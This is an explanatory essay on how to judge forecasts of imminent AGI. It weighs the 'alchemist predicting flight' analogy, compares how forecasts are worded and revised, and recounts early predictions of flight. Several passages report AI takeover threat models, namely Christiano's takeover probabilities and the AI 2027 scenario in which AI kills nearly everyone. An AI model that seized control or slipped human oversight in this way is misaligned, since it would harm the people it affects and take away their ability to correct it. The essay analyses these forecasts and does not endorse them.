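# Judging forecasts of imminent artificial general intelligence, and the comparison with alchemists predicting flight

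## The claim that AGI forecasts are premature, and the comparison with flight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, still hypothetical by most definitions, that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s. As of late 2026, many of them expect it within a few years, as do the heads of several leading AI companies. Critics reply that such forecasts are premature, and some compare a researcher who names a year for AGI to an early alchemist announcing the year in which people would fly. Flight turned out to be possible, but alchemists knew nothing that would have let them predict when. On this view, researchers today also lack the knowledge to put a date on AGI.

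### A forecaster and a critic

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes dated forecasts of AI development, moved its dates forward on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

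Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Both sides can cite this miss, because it suggests that the forecasters understand the process less well than their charts imply and also that they expected too little acceleration.

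On 10 September, two months before that update, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* about AI systems far too capable for people to control: "We have no idea how to create such machines." He added that nobody knows whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations are still missing and larger versions of today's models will not supply them. AI companies answer that their models will find these innovations by programming better versions of themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement. Newport dismisses this as a trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical details.

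The idea is indeed that old. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1964 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea's age is not evidence for or against it. Newport mainly objects that people offer the loop in place of an engineering account. This objection was stronger when nobody could measure any part of the loop, and METR's estimate is an attempt to measure its first stage.

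Lifland and colleagues concentrate on a machine that does AI research, but they also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Newport's doubts are mainly about machines at least that capable. The forecast relies on recursive self-improvement to get from the automated researcher to the more capable machine, so a person could expect the automated researcher in 2027 and still doubt that the more capable machine will follow.

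### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of different tasks, but two people could accept that definition and still expect different things. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, AGI would be like a capable new colleague who does the accounts in the morning, reads a lease after lunch and has learned the booking system by Friday. Superintelligence is more demanding, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess app on a phone already beats the world champion easily, and a superintelligence would outperform the best humans by a similar margin in law, physics, sales and nearly every other kind of cognitive work.

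A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, which engineers train on large amounts of text. It learns to predict what comes next, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message. Companies then train it further to answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs, and so are the agents that many software developers now use. Newport stresses that other AI systems, including ones that drive cars or beat people at games, have very little to do with LLMs. AGI doesn't have to be built on an LLM either, so doubts about LLMs are not necessarily doubts about AGI.

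A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen rather than a yes or no. When a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about seven in ten such days over the long run, so one dry day does not refute the forecast.

The remaining terms concern where such a number comes from. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The builder's last twenty kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases to compare the new one with. If six of the twenty were ready on time, the base rate, meaning how often the thing happened in that class, is 30%. A customer who knows nothing else about the job could take 30% as a prior, the probability a person holds before counting the specific evidence, and raise it on hearing that the cabinets have arrived. Choosing the class is harder. If five of those kitchens needed no plumbing and the builder finished four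 of the five on time, a customer whose kitchen needs no plumbing could defend 80% instead.

The dispute over AGI depends a good deal on priors. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) begins the case for doubt with the prior that "Crazy things rarely happen". On this view, the largest and fastest transformation in history, happening within a few years, would be very crazy.

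### The comparison as an argument

The alchemist comparison has no clear author and circulates in several forms, which do not all make the same point. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, uses it to describe a motive. He writes that AGI has taken over the alchemists' dream of endless riches and life, and that rulers are once again paying for the search. A post on the blog New Savanna (2022) doubts the goal itself. It likens superintelligence to the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold, and raises the question of whether belief in it will fade as slowly as belief in the stone did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, uses flight but not the alchemist, comparing today's AI to an aeroplane and achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon.

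The version that bears on dates is the one about an alchemist predicting flight. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The goal may be possible.
2. The person making the prediction lacks the principles that make it work.
3. Without those principles, a date has no basis.
4. Therefore, people should ignore a confident near date.

Few people contest premise 1 for AGI. Human brains do general intellectual work, and unless they run on something other than physics, some machine could do it too. The premise is harder to establish for superintelligence, and Newport leaves open whether it holds. A safety researcher commenting on one of his earlier pieces argued that the brain's methods would run faster and at larger scale on chips, and that this would be enough to produce superintelligence.

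Premise 2 depends on how well AI researchers now understand what they build, and whether that understanding resembles an alchemist's grasp of lift and drag. Most of Newport's case defends this premise. But he also asserts that *many* innovations remain, and if nobody knows how to build the machine, it is hard to see how anyone could know how many are missing. A fair reply is that the failures of present systems might set a minimum distance to the goal without setting a maximum, just as one can know that a ladder will not reach the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket.

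The answer depends on the list of failures, though, and such lists go out of date. In late 2025, Newport observed in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstration programs. A year later, METR was estimating how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The best illustration for it comes from Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk against fears of runaway AI. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos had to decide whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere alight. They could answer confidently before any test because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has comparable laws for intelligence.

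Some forecasters, however, deny that they need to know the mechanism at all. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could be surer of a coming leap beyond human intelligence than of the technical route to it, which he thought unpredictable and unimportant. Their history also shows the risk of this approach. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams generalised the rate at which coal output doubled into a law of acceleration and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner, but he had no account of what would keep the trend going.

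Fisher and Severini conclude that the disagreement over AI's future is fundamentally about how technology changes, and much less about AI itself. That seems right for premise 3 and for forecasts many decades ahead. It fits less well for forecasts about next year that rest on measurements other people can check.

Premises 2 and 3 also appear without any mention of flight. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a video in which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can state which operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than people, since anyone who could would have built it already. She concludes that it is baseless to claim this will probably happen by 2030, and that there is no rational ground for concern.

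Häggström objects that the argument uses no fact about AGI except that it does not exist yet, so it would rule out concern about every future technology. It would also discredit ordinary forecasts of economic growth, which assume inventions nobody has made yet. Häggström's main example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford's dismissal was sound, and the letter in which Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in August 1939 had no rational basis.

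The objection is strong against Hattiangadi but weaker against the flight analogy. By August 1939 physicists had discovered fission and knew that it released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. They had the principles but not yet the bomb, so premise 2 was false of them. Rutherford's case is more damaging, because in 1933 nobody could have said when nuclear power would arrive, and his confident dismissal of it was no better justified than a confident prediction of its date would have been.

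The step from the premises to the conclusion has the same problem. Someone who has no basis for any date has no basis for ruling out near ones, and should spread the probability over many years, including some in the near future. Ignoring near dates requires a further reason to think them improbable.

Newport was answering Anthropic employees who had said in public that their technology could kill billions of people. One of them was apparently Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on making AI systems behave as intended. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. That estimate is not a "confident" forecast of a near date, so the comparison with flight does not address it.

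Whether premise 2 is true depends on what AI researchers understand. The history of flight tests premise 3, because people predicted flying machines both before and after they knew the principles of flight. Base rates, the record of earlier AI forecasts and measured trends in what AI can do also test premise 3, since each might support a date without a full account of the mechanism. The conclusion depends on how much probability remains on the near years after all this evidence is combined, and on whether the forecast is precise enough to be given a probability.

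### Three meanings of "premature"

People who call a forecast premature may mean that the date is too early, that nobody can justify any date yet, or that it is too early to act. Each of these claims needs different support.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, makes the first claim and sees essentially no chance of AGI within seven years. This is a confident forecast, and it needs evidence about how far off AGI is, just as a forecast of AGI in 2028 does. Hattiangadi makes the second claim, that nobody can justify a date. If that is right, nobody can justify near-certainty that the date lies beyond 2032. Critics often switch between the two claims within a paragraph. Brooks writes that human-level intelligence will be out of reach for a very long time and, in the next sentence, that nobody knows how long. The ladder argument can reconcile the two claims, but only for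 someone who can show that today's methods are a ladder.

The third claim depends on what is at stake as well as on timing. In his 2025 piece, Newport compared safety researchers to scientists designing fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, and said he would start worrying about fences once somebody showed him that cloning was close. The safety researcher in the comments agreed that LLMs will not lead to superintelligence and that it will not arrive within five years, but rejected the inference that worrying can wait. The researcher pointed out that people move a space heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. The researcher also put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about even, and people routinely plan pensions and infrastructure that far ahead.

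In September 2026, Newport still thought that superintelligence was nowhere near and that it was too early to act on it. But he called for immediate intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic, which were pursuing it, because of reckless experiments that had already led to hacking attacks that summer.

Williams doubts that change will be as fast or as large as many forecasters expect, but grants that none of the reasons for doubt is decisive and wants collective decisions to reflect the chance that the forecasters are right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

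Conversely, someone could expect AGI in 2028 and still think it premature to legislate now, because they believe rules written around today's systems would miss the ones that matter.

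## Stating a forecast precisely enough to judge it

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*, which includes nine predictions for the following twelve months. The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is the only one of the nine without a definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counts a prediction with several parts as correct only if all of them come true. "AGI 2027" has no parts to check, so he could defend almost any grade a year later.

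Other people can grade a forecast only if it answers these questions:

1. Which milestone does the forecaster mean?
2. What probability does the forecaster give it, and by what date?
3. If the forecast names a single year, is that the median (the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance) or the mode (the single most likely year)?
4. On what conditions does the forecast hold?
5. What would count as a miss, and who would be able to see it?

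The wording of a milestone can move its forecast date by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably also do every job, so a difference in difficulty hardly explains the 69-year gap. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the phrasing.

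Forecasts often lack probabilities too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's prediction of "powerful AI" by that date. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a chance above 50%, and others sound weaker. The post predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It expects that in early 2027 AI will probably be less capable, perhaps doubling the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies and usually managing tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. These details make the disagreement checkable, although the answer could be delayed if companies keep their strongest systems private.

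### The main forecasts of late 2026

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used the term for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a lower standard than matching the best people. If no such agent exists when 2028 begins, that will not refute Legg's forecast, which gave that outcome a 35% chance. It would still favour a sceptic who had said 10%, because the sceptic gave the same outcome a 90% chance, about 2.6 times Legg's figure.

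Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, uses a more demanding milestone and gives no probability. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces the dates he gave during the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. The June window ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031 and the October window from late 2028 to late 2029, so the near end moved earlier by about eight months and the far end by about twenty.

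Reports differ on what Hassabis expects in that window. According to 澎湃新闻, he defines AGI as a system with *all* the cognitive abilities of the human mind, while Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as human-level cognition across *a broad range* of abilities. A system could meet the second definition years before the first. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Hardly any human could pass this test, but it would give a clear result.

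Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave several probabilities in November that are easy to confuse. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, meaning systems that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go full speed ahead. The 10% figure therefore allows for a slowdown, unlike the one-in-three figure. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports the three-year estimate in its title, which also assumes that the companies take no proactive steps.

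Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a lone person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). That requires both very capable AI and a failure to control it, so his 10% estimate is for a takeover, not for superintelligence. His reasons included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and METR's report on Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

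The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 has a definition, a date and a condition, but it gives the probability only as "likely". Its weakness is that a miss would be hard to identify, because the definition depends on whether a company *would* rather rely on AI researchers alone, and a company might reach that point without dismissing anyone or telling outsiders.

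People who expect AGI to take decades have also given dates. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions), gave a median of 2050 in a survey published in June 2026. Lee reports that LEAP defined the milestone as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. LEAP's milestone is easier except for the cost limit, yet its date is much later, so the definitions can't account for most of the gap. Timing may account for some of it, since the panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report.

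| Forecast | Milestone | Probability and date | Hard to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Which tasks people "typically" can do |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition, "all" or "a broad range" | Two to three years, no probability | Whether the Einstein Test is required |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year, if developers do not slow down | Whether people could control it |
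| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | "Likely" in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | What a company would prefer |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | Which tasks "virtually all" leaves out |
| LEAP panel, June 2026 | Beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times human cost | Median 2050 | How to sample the work |
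| AI academics, 2023 | Every task, or every occupation | Medians 2047 and 2116 | Why the answers differ |

A forecast with a median of 2050 can still give AGI some chance of arriving in 2028, and people with early medians also allow for a long wait. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, whose median for full automation of coding was January 2030, gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Bouchard's claim that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely is easier to judge because it gives that outcome so little probability. A system that clearly qualified as AGI by then would be strong evidence against the claim.

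### Why readers misread the year in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding early in 2027 and then uses AI to build better AI, reaching superintelligence in about a year. In one of the two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and people survive.

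Many readers took the title AI 2027 to mean that its authors thought AGI more likely than not by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single year they considered most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

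The most likely year and the median year differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 28%. The median year is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology usually have this shape, because the technology can't arrive before today but could be delayed for a very long time.

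The misreading was easy to make because the title year had started out as a median. In episode *50* of AXRP, an interview podcast about AI safety research, Lifland recalls that the scenario roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began drafting it. His median had slipped by the time they published, but moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, so they kept it.

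The confusion made later revisions look larger than they were. When the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its dates. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings. These newspapers also treated a website default based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 instead overstates the delay by a year.

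### Following the revisions, one milestone at a time

The group also changed its headline milestone twice. *AI 2027*'s timelines model forecast a superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company's programmers would be if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. From December 2025 the group mostly forecast an Automated Coder, a somewhat lower bar, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 it switched to SAR, which is a higher bar because it also requires research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

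Sorting the forecasts by milestone shows which moves were real.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (as TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI (as TED-AI) | January 2026, with the December 2025 model | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
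| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | January 2030 or later |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's August entry for SAR is an inference. A machine that can replace all researchers can also replace the programmers, so the median for SAR can't be earlier than the median for the Automated Coder.

**In December 2025, the forecast moved later.** With Lifland's settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and counting the computing power that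 experiments need added another. New parameter estimates added the last year, of which only 0.6 came from AI making slower measured progress than the old settings implied. Most of the shift was a real change of mind, but it came from repairing the model and had little to do with news about AI. Lifland had partly allowed for such errors in April 2025, when his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028.

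AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier in April 2026, and gives faster progress in coding agents as the main reason. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total move. Others can check the data behind the doubling times, but the new threshold is a judgement.

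In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast slightly earlier and added two methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest form of the uplift method needs three numbers, which Kokotajlo estimated as a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model, which also counts AI's contribution to its own development, gave him an earlier date.

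Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed many of the inputs himself, and AI Futures Project concedes that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. He also considered how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put this at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

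In the same update, the group changed a condition of its forecasts, which now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied an allowance for government intervention and other slowdowns, although some of the authors had not made one. Anyone who had made that allowance would now give an earlier date, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

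The November 2026 forecasts were much earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast for SAR moved up by about a year, and Lifland's moved up by at least two years in under three months. A reader who compared only the headlines would see hardly any change in Kokotajlo's forecast, because the milestone in his headline changed from an Automated Coder in November 2027 to a SAR in 2027.

The main reason was METR's report of 5 November. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues from that report and other data put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also filtered their main model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, and got a median of February 2027. But those histories are an unusual minority with aggressive assumptions. The model itself may be wrong, and they could not establish why it had missed. Much of the evidence also comes from one company.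 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) points out that METR removed from the public version its specific evidence that computing power does not explain the acceleration.

### Whether frequent revision is a good sign

AI Futures Project notes that since 2001 Legg has given human-level AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, while Kokotajlo's median has moved from 2070 to 2050, 2030, 2027, 2030 and now back to about 2027. Some of that movement comes from how the figures were compiled. The November 2020 entry was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, and the group inferred the 2070 median from a 30% chance by 2040. Even so, a critic could fairly say that someone who knew what AGI required would not change their forecast so much. A defender could answer that the last eight years brought a lot of news, and that a forecaster who ignored it would be worse.

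Probability theory can help show whether a forecaster revises too much or too little, which counting the revisions can't settle. Take one fixed event, such as SAR before 2029. A coherent forecaster can't expect the next revision to go in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident now. If the first probability is *p*, the squares of all the later changes, including the final change to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should therefore add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A move from 50% to 80% adds 0.09, so going up, back down and up again adds 0.27. One event is too few to judge a forecaster, but over many events, those who regularly exceed the expected total are reacting to noise, and those who regularly fall short of it are reacting too little to new evidence.

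A more practical test is to have forecasters write down in advance what evidence would change their date, in which direction and by how much, and then compare their later changes with the list. Kokotajlo wrote part of such a list in December 2025. He said he would move his date earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace or accelerated. He would treat AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and a mere doubling as evidence for longer ones. He also wanted data on coding uplift, and said he would rework his estimates around it when he had a reliable trend.

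His revisions in April and August were in the right direction. The time-horizon trend stayed fast, Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year, and he moved his forecast earlier. He also built the uplift method much as he had promised. But in December he had written that he had private information and expected to move towards shorter timelines once he knew more. By the rule above he should have moved then, so part of the April revision was late. Mowshowitz similarly complains that people reacting to METR's report in November were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

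The size of the November update is harder to defend. Kokotajlo had not specified in his list how far an acceleration like the one METR estimated should move the date. In August Lifland had given an Automated Coder only a 10% chance by June 2027, but in November he thought the more difficult SAR was likely by the end of 2027. Most of that change came from one report on one company. A reader can reasonably accept that the evidence points to earlier dates and still give the new medians less weight than the forecasters do.

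Some of Lifland's own revisions to his forecast are clearer examples of weak grounding. His median forecast for AGI moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by mid-2024. He has since written that he forgets exactly why it moved, and that the last change came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

Sceptics can take the same test. In late 2025, for example, Newport could have said how much he would change his view if coding models got well past simple demonstrations within a year.

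## What early predictions of flight got right and wrong

An alchemist once predicted that he would fly, and he came close to giving a date. John Damian, an Italian at the court of James IV of Scotland, had already spent a good deal of the king's money trying to make gold. In 1507, according to a history that Bishop John Lesley wrote about seventy years later, Damian said he would fly to France and arrive before a party of ambassadors. He put on feathered wings, jumped from the wall of Stirling Castle and broke his thigh. He blamed the hen feathers in the wings, saying that hens long for the dunghill and not the sky. The poet William Dunbar, who was at the same court, mocked the flight in verse, so some attempt probably took place, 396 years before powered flight, though most of the details come from Lesley alone.

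The comparison between AGI forecasters and alchemists suits Damian very well. But people kept predicting flight for four centuries after him as they learned more about it, so their record is a better test of when a predicted date becomes informative.

### Believers who knew only that birds fly

Around the year 1000 Eilmer, a monk of Malmesbury in England, fastened wings to his hands and feet and jumped from a tower. William of Malmesbury, a chronicler at the same abbey in the 1120s, wrote that Eilmer glided for more than a furlong (about 200 metres) before he fell and broke his legs. Eilmer said he fell because he had forgotten to give himself a tail. His explanation was better than Damian's, because a tail does steady a glider, but nobody developed the idea further.

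Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar who also wrote about alchemy, described a flying machine in a letter of about 1260. A man would sit in the middle and turn a device that made artificial wings beat the air. Bacon admitted that he had never seen such a machine or met anyone who had, but he said he knew a wise man who had worked out how to make one. He did not say when one would be built. He was right that people could build flying machines, but the first successful airplanes came about 640 years later and did not fly by beating their wings.

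In 1809, George Cayley, an English landowner and engineer, used figures to explain why people could not fly by beating wings. A bird's chest muscles make up more than two-thirds of its muscular strength, while the muscles a man could use to flap wings probably make up no more than a tenth of his. Neither Bacon nor Damian could have known that this was the obstacle.

### Cayley had the principles and still got the date wrong

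*The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003) begins the real story of the aeroplane in 1804, when Cayley launched a glider about a metre long with a fixed wing, a body and a tail. Earlier inventors had looked for a single mechanism to provide lift, propulsion and control, as a bird's wing does. Cayley treated these as separate problems. A fixed wing, tilted slightly upwards, would hold the machine up as long as something else pushed it forward fast enough.

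He could then calculate the forward force the machine needed. In his example, a man and machine weighing 200 pounds are held up by 200 square feet of wing and move at 35 feet per second, which takes a forward force of 21 pounds. Power is force times speed, so the machine needs 735 foot-pounds per second, or about 1.3 horsepower. Each horsepower therefore holds up about 150 pounds, ignoring the drag of the body and losses in the propeller.

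Cayley also estimated that a light one-horsepower steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh 163 pounds. By his own figures, that engine could not have lifted itself. But he expected to do better with larger wings at a flatter angle, and he knew of an experimental engine, burning oil of tar, that might weigh only 50 pounds. This made him confident that flight would "soon be brought home to man's general convenience", at 20 to 100 miles per hour. The speeds were about right for the first decade of aeroplanes, but the first of them did not fly for another 94 years.

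Cayley knew most of the principles of flight, but he still badly misjudged when it would arrive because he had no good way to tell when somebody would build a light enough engine. He soon turned to balloons and airships for about four decades, and Hansen and colleagues think the lack of such an engine was probably the reason. His case fits poorly with the flight analogy, in which the alchemist's problem is that he doesn't know the principles.

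The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had an engine of about 12.5 horsepower, so each horsepower carried about 60 pounds. Dividing an engine's weight per horsepower by 60 gives the share of a similar machine's total weight that the engine would take up, which helps show whether the engine was light enough for flight.

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Share of the machine's weight |
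|---|---|---|
| Cayley's proposed steam engine, 1809, with an hour's coal and water | 163 | 272% |
| Oil-of-tar engine, as Cayley described it in 1809, without fuel | 50 | 83% |
| Otto Lilienthal's carbonic-acid motor, about 1894 | Under 12.5 | Under 21% |
| Hiram Maxim's steam plant, 1896 | 11 | 18% |
| Samuel Langley's petrol engine, 1903 | About 4 | 7% |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | 16 | 27% |

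At 272% flight is impossible, and at 83% almost nothing is left for the wings and the pilot. By the mid-1890s engines were light enough. But the engine that finally flew was the heaviest for its power of the last four in the table. Anyone who tracked only engine weight, and correctly worked out the threshold, would have expected aeroplanes about ten years too early.

Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent heavily on a biplane that had plenty of power but no effective controls. It weighed nearly four tons and had engines of 360 horsepower, so each horsepower had to lift only about 22 pounds. In 1894 it rose a few inches from its track and crashed into a guard rail.

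### Lift tables, a wind tunnel and control

Lilienthal, a German engineer who made steam engines for a living, worked on wings first. Before flying, he measured the lift of curved surfaces at different angles and published tables that other people could use. The Lilienthal Museum's *Short Biography of Otto Lilienthal* reports that his first glides, in 1891, covered about 80 feet, and his best of 1893 about 800. He steered by swinging his body to shift the centre of gravity, and this worked until 9 August 1896, when he lost control in rising warm air and crashed. He died the next day, having made about 2,000 glides.

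Most experimenters concluded that an aeroplane had to be stable by itself. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, concluded that it didn't, because a bicycle is also unstable and a practised rider hardly notices. In 1899 the brothers built a kite whose wings they could twist from the ground, so that one side lifted more than the other and the kite rolled.

The Wright brothers' full-size gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated from Lilienthal's tables. Much of the error came from a figure by John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer, who had estimated that air moving at 21 feet per second exerts one pound of force on a flat square foot. The true speed is nearer 26, so anyone who used Smeaton's figure overestimated lift by about half. Cayley had measured 23.6 in 1809 and published it, but Smeaton's figure stayed in use.

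The Wright brothers built a six-foot wind tunnel in the back of their shop and tested about 200 wing shapes. They used these measurements to design their 1902 glider, which flew well and turned under control, using a movable rudder linked to the twisting wings. They treated the propeller as a rotating wing and designed it from the same data. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest covering about 850 feet in just under a minute.

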